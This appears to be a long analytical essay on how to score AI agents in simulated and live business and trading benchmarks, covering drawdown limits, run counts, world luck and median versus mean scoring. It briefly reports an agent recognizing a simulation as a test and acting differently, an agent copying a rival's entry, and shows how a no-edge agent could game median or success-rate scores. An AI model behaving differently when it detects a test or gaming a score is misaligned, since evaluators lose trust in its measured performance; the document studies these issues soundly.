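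An applicant with no edge who tries to make about $1,500 on each of two days has a 33% chance of passing, before trading costs. On the first day, the floor is $2,000 below the balance, so the chance of making $1,500 before hitting the floor is 2,000/3,500, or 57%. The floor then rises by $1,500, so the chance is the same on the second day. For the $150,000 account, the same plan works 25% of the time.

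Applicants can also try again. Topstep charges $49 to reset a $50,000 account and doesn't limit the number of attempts. With a 33% chance of passing each time, an applicant who tries three times has about a 69% chance of passing at least once. Repeated attempts are normal in this industry. Finance Magnates' *Only 7% of 300,000 Prop Trading Accounts Achieved Payouts* gives an average of $800 in fees per account, typically for three evaluations.

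Human applicants do worse than these calculations might suggest. In one month's figures from ATFunded, another of these firms, 22.6% of traders passed the first phase of the evaluation and 26.9% of those in the second phase passed it, according to Finance Magnates' *Prop Firm ATFunded Reports 6% of Traders Reached Funded Status*. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall pass rate of about 6%. A third firm, The Funded Trader, reported that 1 trader in 20 passes.

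Firms set different targets, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 33%. Still, nothing in them suggests that most applicants have an edge. Trading costs, impatience and bets that are too large for the limit could all push the rate below what luck alone would produce. Traders who had passed ATFunded's first phase also passed the second at nearly the same rate as newcomers passed the first. If the first phase had selected strongly for skill, they should have done much better in the second, unless it was much harder.

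A firm that charges a fee for each attempt can tolerate an unreliable test. Anyone using the same format to evaluate AI agents would need to set a larger profit target relative to the loss limit and count every attempt.

### A shop has to spend before it earns

In a business test, an agent can have a large drawdown without gambling. The best evidence comes from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year. It bargains with suppliers, some of whom are fraudulent, buys stock, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Fixed formulas determine how much customers buy, and two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money. The agent therefore has little to gamble on except its own guesses about suppliers and demand.

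Fan and colleagues ran 18 models for five years each. They scored each agent on its money at the end of the year, counting its bank balance, its sales platform balance and payments on the way from customers, but not unsold stock. They also reported each run's largest fall in total assets, divided by its highest total assets during the year.

| Model | Average final assets | Average fall, as a share of the year's peak | Average lowest bank balance | Bankrupt runs |
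|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 28% | ¥700 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 14% | ¥1,300 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 59% | −¥3,500 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 13% | ¥11,100 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | ¥301,000 | 13% | ¥47,700 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ¥190,000 | 17% | ¥67,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 98% | −¥4,600 | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its stake by 14 on average and never went bankrupt, but it would have failed a 20% drawdown limit in an average year. Fable 5 would have won instead, with just over half as much money. Only five of the 18 models had an average drawdown below 20%.

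Even these figures understate the problem, because the measure divides by the year's highest assets, which may come long after the fall. Suppose an agent spends ¥80,000 on stock in January and has ¥1.4 million in December. Because unsold stock counts for nothing, its drawdown is 80% by the usual definition, but only about 6% on this measure. Under the usual definition, a 20% limit would let the agent spend only ¥20,000 on stock, store fees and running costs before the first customers' money arrived.

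The agent pays its suppliers immediately, but its revenue spends nine days in escrow after the goods ship, and the agent must then withdraw it. In one example, the agent pays ¥2,447 for 40 units on the day it orders them and receives the first cash from them on day 16. No run had any revenue available before day 15, and 49 of the 90 runs had their lowest cash balance in January.

Some agents did spend too much. An agent goes bankrupt if its bank balance is negative for ten days in a row, which happened in ten of the 90 runs, across four models. Two GPT-5.5 runs were bankrupt by day 17, before receiving any revenue. The model's other three runs must have averaged almost ¥1.2 million, so its results look rather like a gambler's, even though the market was the same in all five runs.

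Other cash shortages arose because agents hadn't transferred money they already had, not because they took risks. Across all runs, agents started 177 days with a negative bank balance, and on 66 of those days they had enough money in their platform account to cover the shortfall. A limit on the bank balance would have counted the untransferred money as a loss.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a large cash buffer helps an agent survive but limits its growth. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two biggest earners had the smallest buffers of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. This is a correlation across a small number of models, and poor growth might partly explain the large buffers, because an agent that can't find good products has less reason to spend its cash. But money kept in reserve during the first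 weeks can't buy stock to sell, which supports their view.

Valuing unsold stock at what the agent paid for it would keep purchases from registering as losses, but it can also hide a failing business for months. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day of the year and spent three fifths of its stake on stock. It had sold only 1,428 units when it went bankrupt in May. Valuing the stock at cost would have concealed much of the damage until then. Gradually writing off stock that wasn't selling would have revealed the loss earlier, while still letting the agent buy the stock.

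## How many runs are needed, and what makes them independent?

The large differences between GPT-5.5's five runs of E-Commerce Bench came entirely from the agent, because all five runs used the same market. Language models generate text partly at random, and a slightly different first email to a supplier can lead to a very different business. An evaluator can average out this *agent luck* by repeating the test.

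*World luck* comes from the conditions the agent meets, such as what customers want that month, which suppliers fail or who wins the football matches. These conditions make up the run's *world*, and several runs can share one. In all 25 runs of KellyBench, for example, the agents bet on the same football season. Repeating a test in the same world does not reduce world luck.

### New worlds are worth more than repeat runs

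The score in a single run is the sum of the agent's true average over all worlds, a bonus or penalty for this particular world, and a bonus or penalty for how the agent happened to behave. Suppose the world part has variance σ_w² and the agent part has variance σ_a². If the evaluator runs the agent n times in each of k worlds, the variance of the average score is

σ_w²/k + σ_a²/(kn).

With n runs in each of k worlds, the average contains kn independent draws of agent luck but only k draws of world luck. With a single world, the variance from world luck stays at σ_w² however large n becomes.

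As an example, suppose the final balance has a standard deviation of $3,000 between worlds and $4,000 between runs in the same world.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1 world | 1 | $5,000 |
| 10 runs in 1 world | 10 | $3,256 |
| 100 runs in 1 world | 100 | $3,027 |
| 1 run in each of 3 worlds | 3 | $2,887 |
| 1 run in each of 10 worlds | 10 | $1,581 |
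| 1 run in each of 100 worlds | 100 | $500 |

Three runs in three different worlds give a more precise average than any number of runs in one world. An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of runs should therefore use a new world for each. (It is still worth repeating a few worlds, since otherwise nobody can tell how much of the spread is agent luck.)

Running two models in the same worlds helps in comparing them. If a busy month adds $3,000 to both balances, the difference between them doesn't change. But a month when customers want luxury goods may help an agent that charges high prices and hurt one that discounts. This kind of luck still affects the comparison, and only more worlds can average it out. The best plan is to test every model in the same large set of worlds.

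### Five runs of a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how much an agent's results can vary between runs, even in a simple business. Each model ran a simulated vending machine, usually five times, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. Only three of its five runs made a gain, compared with four of five for o3-mini, whose average was less than half as high. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, tried to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee. One person also ran the simulation for five hours and finished with $844, but a single run can't show how much human results vary.

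In Vending-Bench 2, each run lasts a simulated year and only the bank balance counts. Andon Labs averages five of these years for its leaderboard, which had these models at the top in September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

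If the ± figures are standard errors, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If they are standard deviations of single runs, the lead is about four standard errors. In either case, the $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages over six runs for each of three newer models: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its lead over Astra is smaller than Astra's ± figure, so it is uncertain which model ranks first.

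More runs also can't correct an error that every run shares. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth with $9,628, identified the simulation as a test and recalled the paper that describes it. It treated its trading partners as possibly fake, placed only small orders and missed the wholesale prices. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributed the poor result only partly to this caution. If Fable responds this way in every run, the average will converge on its performance in a test it has recognized.

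### Ten runs in one market

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually careful check of whether repeated runs agree. In its simulation, the agent has $80,000 and 30 simulated days to run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. Fifteen models each ran the shop ten times in the same world.

They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For single runs it was r = 0.626, so more than a third of the variance was agent luck. Averaging m runs divides the agent's part by m, which raises the correlation to

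mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

That gives 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. Pan and colleagues also randomly split each model's ten runs into two groups of five and ranked the models on each group. Over 50,000 splits, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898 and agreed on the top three models 98.7% of the time.

These figures are high partly because the models are so different. The best averaged $188,488 and the worst $20,856. The top three are much closer together:

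| Model | Average | Standard deviation of single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 |

The same calculation for these three alone gives an intraclass correlation of zero, because their averages differ by less than we would expect from agent luck. The test can therefore reliably identify the leading group, but it can't reliably show which member of that group is best.

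The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap between two models' average results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly 16/d² runs per model, where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of single runs. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about a third of a standard deviation, so confirming it would take nearly 140 runs of each. Large gaps need far fewer runs. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2. A single run would be enough to distinguish that result from any current model's.

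All of this applies to one world, and ten runs there can't distinguish a model that is good at business from one whose habits happen to suit that market. The leading models have different habits. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept an average margin of 52% and sold two thirds of its stock, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 39% and sold 94%. In a market with poorer customers, their ranking might reverse.

If a fifth of the measured variance between models came from this kind of fit, the ten-run averages would have a reliability of 0.76 instead of 0.944 as a measure of general business skill. More runs in the same world could not raise it above 0.8. Ten runs, each in a different world, would reach 0.91.

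Pan and colleagues say that robustness across markets is a separate question. Their simulator can create other worlds, and they used ten to compare scripted strategies. A strategy that responded to incidents affecting products, suppliers and routes averaged $106,693, compared with $103,106 for one that ignored them, but it did better in only eight of the ten worlds. An evaluator who used only one of the other two worlds would have missed this advantage, however many times they repeated the comparison.

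### Three different months

*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated world. It modelled 30 days at a *kirana*, a small Indian general store, with copies of one language model acting as manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. A number called the seed determined the opening stock and cash, the customers and the suppliers. Each of four models ran the shop once in each of three months, and the table gives the profits in rupees.

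| Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3,829 | 28,540 | 8,681 | 13,683 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37,226 | −40,762 | −7,656 | −3,730 |
| LFM2.5-8B | −120,840 | −138,379 | −120,443 | −126,554 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −143,967 | −256,772 | −179,495 | −193,411 |

In every month, Qwen and Gemma both beat LFM2.5, which beat gpt-oss. The average gap between Qwen and Gemma is about 17,400 rupees, with a standard error of about 29,700, so Churiwal and colleagues sensibly report them as a pair.

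The data don't establish their other conclusion from Gemma's results, that the month matters as much as the model. With one run per model per month, a bad month can't be distinguished from a bad run. Qwen had its best result in month 2, when Gemma had its worst. A scripted shopkeeper that follows fixed rules has no agent luck, so its earnings are a useful gauge of world luck. By this gauge month 2 was a good month, since the shopkeeper earned 106,825 rupees, slightly more than its three-month average of 103,434.

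The two weakest models and a shop that nobody managed also did badly in month 2, though, so perhaps the quality of management mattered more than usual that month. A second run of each model in each month would help settle this and would need only 12 more runs.

### Agents that think alike

Repeat runs can differ so much that the choice of model hardly matters. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents a long history of futures prices with the dates and instrument names hidden. The agents had to build a program that predicted which instruments would do best over the next 20 trading days. Their score was the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes. Four Claude models ran each of ten prompts five times. The prompts ranged from a fully specified recipe to little more than a request for a high score.

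Under the fully specified prompt, the choice of language model explained 18% of the variance in predictive power. That overstates the difference between models, because with four models and 20 runs, chance alone would be expected to produce about 16%. The choice of model explained less than half of the variance for seven of the ten prompts. The highest share was 71%, for a prompt that asked for one particular machine-learning method.

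World luck had a larger effect. In the practice year before the four test years, the market moved against its earlier patterns. Of the valid runs, 96% had a negative score in the practice year, while 98% had a positive score in all four test years. An evaluator who had used only the practice year would have judged nearly every agent worse than useless, with about 180 runs supporting that judgment.

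Bencsik and colleagues also let agents bet virtual money on their predictions. The results of Claude Opus 5.5 agents with the same prompt rose and fell on the same days, because the agents had built similar programs. When each pair of n agents has a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. In one experiment r was 0.81, so eight Opus agents were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more agents could never take this above 1/0.81, or 1.23. Pairs of Kimi K3 agents had correlations of 0.44 to 0.51, so eight of them would be worth about two.

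This is the earlier variance formula with k = 1. In the vending example above, world luck accounts for 9/25 of the variance, so two runs in the same world have a correlation of 0.36, and ten of them are equivalent to 2.4 independent runs. Bencsik and colleagues note that all their repeats use the same market history, so the repeats can't show whether a result would hold in a different one.

### Live tests have one world at a time

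Agents that run at the same time with real customers or real prices face the same market conditions. For example, all 32 results of Alpha Arena's season 1.5 came from the same two weeks of trading in US technology stocks.

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each model had five businesses, which gives some idea of agent luck. Andon Labs lists losses of $95, $104, $134, $177 and $503 for Claude Fable 5.2. The largest, from a site selling same-day funeral programs, made up half of Claude's total. GPT-6.2 Astra lost between $18 and $254 per business. Its average loss was $113 smaller than Claude's, but the standard error of that difference is about $88, so the order of the top two could be luck. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is about three standard errors and looks real, at least for that week. Faisal reports that all fifteen businesses launched on November 30, which was Cyber Monday and therefore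 not a typical day to start advertising a new online shop.

Copies can also affect each other. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs gives results for the same three models alone and together:

| Model | Average alone | Average in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

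GPT-6 Sol and Grok each made about a quarter less in competition, while Opus made only an eighth less, which moved it narrowly ahead of Grok. Ten copies of one agent in a live test would probably reduce each other's earnings even more, since they would tend to have the same ideas and bid for the same advertisements. Agents can also copy each other, as at least one did on Bencsik and colleagues' platform when it took a rival's entry from the top of the public practice ranking. The rival had deliberately reversed its predictions to fit the misleading practice year, and bets of that kind nearly always lost.

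An evaluator running live tests can get new conditions by waiting. Ten three-month runs, one after another, would take two and a half years, and the model would be obsolete by then. Starting a run every month would cut this to a year, but each run would share two of its three months with the next.

Money also limits the number of runs. Bencsik and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of one standard deviation between two models takes 17 runs of each. At Suleyman's stake of $100,000, that would tie up $3.4 million. Simulations need no real stake, but they do incur computing fees. One Vending-Bench 2 run costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra, according to Andon Labs. A KellyBench run can cost about $2,000. At Astra's price for Vending-Bench 2, running ten models once in each of ten worlds would cost $81,000.

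### Deciding on the runs beforehand

Costs like these tempt operators to stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose an operator runs an agent five times, tests the result at the 5% level, and adds five more runs only if the result is not significant. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%, and it rises further with each extension. Operators should therefore fix the number of runs before starting.

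Fixing the number of runs doesn't help if the operator can hide some of the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by letting visitors vote between two anonymous answers, allowed a few companies to test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Most of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge. But the bias follows from arithmetic, because the best of several varying results is always above their average. If a developer ran Claude Fable 5 ten times in Business Arena and published only the best run, the expected result would be about $217,000, well above Gemini's winning average.

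Private runs also let a developer practice on the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer who can run the same simulated market in private could similarly tune a model to that market. To prevent this, an operator could draw the simulated markets at random after developers have submitted their models.

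Singh and colleagues want the organizers to publish every result, with no way to withdraw a score, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. For a money-earning test, the operator could go further and publicly register the plan beforehand, including the model versions, the number of runs and worlds, and how the score will combine them.

The plan also has to define what counts as a run. In two of Bencsik and colleagues' experiments, eight of the 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a bet. Counting them as zeros gives an average return of 2.2%, and leaving them out doubles it to 4.4%. Either rule is defensible if the operator chooses it before seeing the results. Bencsik and colleagues acknowledge that they chose all their analyses afterward. Of their 27 significance tests, 14 gave a p-value below 5%, and only seven of those remained significant after correction for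 the number of tests.

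## Should the score be the best, the mean, the median or the worst run?

An evaluator who runs an agent five times has to turn five final balances into one score. Suppose an agent with no edge stakes everything in each run on a 10% chance of 10x, and the five runs are independent. At least one bet wins in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of tests, and in those tests the best run is 10x and the mean is at least 2x. The median is 10x only if at least three bets win, which has a probability of 0.86%. The worst run is 10x only if all five win, which has a probability of 0.001%.

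Reporting the best run therefore makes a lucky 10x four times as likely as running the test once. Coding benchmarks often report something similar, called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense for code because a programmer can test all the programs and keep one that works, but an investor has already paid for the losing runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

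The mean counts the losing runs, but an agent that knows the number of runs can adjust its bets to match. If it bets on a 2% chance of 50x instead of a 10% chance of 10x, one win lifts the mean of five runs to 10x. It gets at least one win in 9.6% of tests, barely below the 10% for a single run. More runs don't help much, because the agent can lengthen the odds further, and its chance never falls below 9.5%. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the multiple that counts from any one run. With a limit of 10x, the mean reaches 10x only if all five bets win.

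### Gaming the median

Scoring by the median deters long-shot bets, but an agent can still get a good score without skill by making bets that usually win. An agent with no edge that bets until it has either 1.5 times its starting money or nothing succeeds two times in three. The median of five runs is then a 50% gain in 79% of tests, even though a third of all runs end in ruin and only 13% of tests have no ruined run.

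The table gives the highest chance that a no-edge agent has of showing each multiple, if its runs are independent.

| Target | One run | Best of five | Median of five | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 83% | 99.99% | 96% | 40% |
| 1.5x | 67% | 99.6% | 79% | 13% |
| 2x | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 3x | 33% | 87% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 10x | 10% | 41% | 0.86% | 0.001% |

An agent is more likely to reach a target below 2x by luck when the score is the median of five runs than when it is a single run. Adding runs makes this worse. With 25 runs, the agent that aims for 1.5x shows a median gain of 50% in 96% of tests.

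There is a limit to how far this can go. By the 1/m rule, at most a share 1/m of a very large number of runs can end with m times the stake or more. If a share q of them do, then

m ≤ 1/q.

For the median, q is a half, so the limit is 2x. Three quarters of the runs reach or exceed the lower quartile, so its limit is about 1.33x. All runs reach or exceed the worst one, so its limit is 1x.

The agent can get close to a median of 2x but can't rely on reaching it, since a bet that doubles the stake wins only half the time. If it aims for 1.9x, its median reaches that target in 55% of five-run tests and 95% of 1,001-run tests.

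The loss limit described earlier lowers the median that a no-edge agent can reach. If software guarantees that no run loses more than 20%, the agent can reach at most 1.2x in half of its runs, so its highest possible median over many runs is 1.2x.

All of this depends on the runs being independent. If the agent bets on the same football match in all five runs, the runs win or lose together, and even the worst one returns 10x one time in ten.

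### What happens to GPT-5.5

In E-Commerce Bench, two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt, ending about ¥10,500 in debt, while the other three averaged almost ¥1.2 million. These results look like those of an agent gaming the median, although nothing suggests that this was deliberate.

Fan and colleagues plot the individual runs but print only averages and standard deviations for most models. These figures limit what the median and worst result could be. If five results have a standard deviation of s, their median is within 0.73s of the mean, and the worst result is between 0.45s and 1.79s below the mean. For GPT-5.5, the two known balances narrow the range further. The table gives the possible values in thousands of yuan, for a stake of 100.

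| Model | Mean | Median | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 1,200 to 1,660 | 870 to 1,290 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 670 to 940 | 470 to 720 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 810 to 990 | −10.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 110 to 190 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 60 to 80 | 45 to 64 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first by the mean, the median and the worst run. GPT-5.5 ranks third by the mean and second or third by the median. Its median would be the same if its two bankrupt runs had broken even. By its worst run, it ranks 15th or lower out of 18, behind all 14 models that never went bankrupt.

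Ranking models by their worst run puts Kimi K2.6, which lost money in all five runs, above Qwen3.7-Max, whose runs ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. The worst result also tends to fall as an evaluator adds runs, so a model with ten runs is at a disadvantage against one with five.

Most tests of this kind report the mean. For example, the main results table in *MerchantBench* (2026), another simulated year of online selling, gives averages over three runs. A reader can't tell from an average alone whether a model had three mediocre years or two excellent years and one that ended in bankruptcy.

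### The interquartile mean

The *interquartile mean*, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) introduced it to researchers who train software by trial and error and often have only a few runs to compare. The interquartile mean limits the effect of outliers while losing less statistical power than the median, as *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If scores follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more runs than the mean for the same precision, and the interquartile mean needs about 20% more.

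When a quarter of the runs isn't a whole number, the interquartile mean counts some runs in part. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the formula for three runs, in which the middle run gets two thirds of the weight and the others get a sixth each. With five runs, the same method drops the best and worst and weights the remaining three 30%, 40% and 30%, in order of score.

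The interquartile mean is harder to game than the median. Suppose the middle half of a large number of runs averages x, as a multiple of starting money. Every run in the top quarter did at least as well as the middle half, so the top three quarters together contribute at least 0.75x to the overall average. For a no-edge agent that average is 1, so x can't exceed 4/3, compared with 2 for the median. In a five-run test, the agent that aims for 1.5 times its starting money shows a 50% gain 46% of the time under the interquartile mean, compared with 79% under the median.

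KellyBench, the football betting test, shows how much the choice can matter. Grady and colleagues describe most of the individual runs, and the published averages supply nearly all the missing ones. (For GPT-5.4, they leave only a range.)

| Model | Best | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median | Worst | Runs that kept the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.1% | −7.9% | −13% to −14% | −4% to −20% | −32.9% | 1 of 5 |
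| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21.5% | −11.2% | −11.3% | −13.8% | −44.7% | 1 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −14.3% | −51.6% | −48.3% | −51.9% | −100% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7% | −66.0% | −89.1% | −100% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −77.7% | −89.6% | −90.0% | −88.6% | −100% | 0 of 5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second by its best run but last by its median, because three of its five runs ended in ruin. Its median is even lower than that of Kimi K2.5, which lost at least three quarters of its money in every run.

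The interquartile mean swaps the top two, putting Claude ahead of GPT-5.4, because it excludes GPT-5.4's best run, which made its profit from a single lucky bet. Claude's lead is only two or three percentage points, far too small to show that it is the better bettor. GPT-5.4's lead under the mean was also too small to show that GPT-5.4 is better.

### Counting successful runs

The last column of the table counts the runs that kept the stake, meaning they finished with at least as much money as they started with. This count is easy to understand, and a very large win adds no more to it than a small one. However, it discards most of the information. One Claude run that started with £220 and ended with £219 counts as a failure, just like the runs that lost everything. In E-Commerce Bench, ten of the 18 models had all five runs on the same side of the stake, so each would score either 0% or 100%.

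With only five runs, the share also moves in steps of 20 percentage points. Grady and colleagues made a finer estimate for Claude by repeatedly picking one of its five runs at random and drawing a new season's worth of daily returns from it. About a third of the 50,000 seasons simulated this way made a profit, compared with one of the five real runs. But every return came from the same football season, so the estimate can't account for world luck.

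The share is also easy to game, since an agent that does nothing always keeps its stake. Requiring a small profit barely helps, because an agent with no edge can make 1% in 99% of its runs by accepting a 1% chance of losing its whole stake in each.

A stricter measure is *pass^k*, the chance that all of k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed it for agents that do jobs such as customer service, where reliability matters more than an occasional success. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate is

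pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

The pass^k estimate is very unstable when k is close to n, the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an estimated pass^8 of 2.2% for an example agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs, and treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is right on average over many tests, but a single test can be far off. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%.

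Rankings by pass^k can differ a lot from rankings by average success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra was fifth by average success, at 58.3%, and second by pass^20, at 46.9%. If Astra's chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only about one task in 50,000. So its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks, and it was almost perfectly reliable on many others.

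A money-earning test usually has only one task, which makes pass^k less informative. If an agent reaches the target with probability p, its pass^5 is p⁵, which ranks agents in the same order as p. The measure becomes useful when the test covers several worlds. Suppose two agents each succeed in half their runs. If one always succeeds in half of the worlds and always fails in the others, its pass^5 is 50%. If the other has an even chance in every world, its pass^5 is about 3%. An evaluator needs several runs in the same world to see this difference, which is another reason to repeat at least a few worlds.

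Luck can still produce a good pass^k if the target is low. A no-edge agent's chance of reaching m times the stake in all of k runs is at most 1/mᵏ. For a 10% profit, that limit is 62% over five runs and 15% over 20. SharpeBench, the trading benchmark, requires agents to pass on reliability as well as on their deflated Sharpe ratio. *Introducing SharpeBench* (Toca, 2026) explains that a good overall figure can hide a strategy that usually works but sometimes fails disastrously.

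*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the formula for pass^k also assumes that earlier runs don't affect later ones. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, which starts afresh each time, but much harder with real customers. If an agent annoys a supplier or gets its advertising account banned in the first run, the second run starts at a disadvantage.

### The geometric mean

Averaging the log-wealth scores from the section on Kelly gives almost as much protection against luck as pass^k, and it doesn't require every run to reach the target. It ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean, which for five runs is the fifth root of the product of their multiples. If the runs are independent and the agent has no edge, this product is 1 on average, so the 1/m rule applies to it. The chance that the geometric mean reaches 1.5x is at most 1/1.5⁵, or 13%, which is the same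 limit as for the worst run. But an agent can reach a geometric mean of 1.5x by making 3x in one run and 1.3x in each of the other four.

It has the same problem with bankrupt runs as the log-wealth score, so GPT-5.5 would tie with every other model that went bankrupt in any run. If each run has a minimum score, the choice of minimum determines how much a bankruptcy lowers the overall score.

### Rare large gains

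The median does not reflect rare large gains, even when they come from skill. Suppose an agent finds business ideas that have a 20% chance of returning ten times the stake and otherwise lose everything. Its expected multiple is 2x, but the median of five runs is zero in 94% of tests. The no-edge agent that aims for 1.5x would have a higher median than this agent about three quarters of the time.

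The mean is the right measure for an investor who can spread money over many independent runs, because the total return depends only on the average. The interquartile mean, the worst run and pass^k would usually be the wrong measures for that investor. Someone who puts all their savings into one shop should care more about how often the agent fails.

An evaluator needs many runs to detect this kind of skill from the mean. The skilled agent's multiple has a standard deviation of 4, so the evaluator needs about 125 runs for an 80% chance of showing that its average is above 1x. In a third of five-run tests, none of the agent's ideas succeeds, so its mean is zero too.

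## Do these designs still measure skill at running a business?

A shop's unsold stock has no market price, so an evaluator has to choose a rule for valuing it. That choice can change an agent's drawdown and Sharpe ratio even when the agent's actions are the same.

### What a room full of lamps is worth

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and spends $6,000 on 400 lamps at $15 each. It sells 100 lamps a week at $25, and after four weeks it has $14,000 and no lamps, so the purchase was a good one. The table shows the agent's wealth with unsold lamps valued at zero, at 85% of cost, and at full cost.

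| | Lamps worth nothing | Lamps at 85% of cost | Lamps at full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Just after the purchase | $4,000 | $9,100 | $10,000 |
| After week 1 | $6,500 | $10,325 | $11,000 |
| After week 2 | $9,000 | $11,550 | $12,000 |
| After week 3 | $11,500 | $12,775 | $13,000 |
| After week 4 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Maximum drawdown | 60% | 9% | 0% |
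| Weekly Sharpe ratio | 0.4 | 2.3 | 8.8 |

The agent fails a 20% drawdown limit if the lamps are valued at zero and passes otherwise. The Sharpe ratio, calculated here from the weekly values with a risk-free rate of zero, varies by a factor of 22. The profit is $4,000 in every column, because the valuation rule affects profit only if stock is left at the end.

Fan and colleagues count unsold stock as worth nothing in E-Commerce Bench, and an agent that gives up on its stock gets back only 10% of what it paid. In Business Arena, a simulated 30-day shop, Pan and colleagues count unsold stock at 85% of cost and money still owed by customers at 97%. An agent there can also sell its stock for 85% of cost at any time. Both simulators fix the clearance price, which a real shop doesn't know in advance. If an agent bought $6,000 of lamps and nobody wanted them, it would lose $900 in Business Arena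 and $5,400 in E-Commerce Bench, so the same purchase is much riskier in E-Commerce Bench.

Customers are hard to value too. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each agent a simulated software company with $1 million, no customers and 500 days to run it. The score is the cash left on the last day. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. A subscription company without subscribers is worth little beyond its cash, but the score counts only the cash. A test with a known closing date and a cash score therefore partly measures how well an agent can wind a business down.

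### Slow returns and few bets

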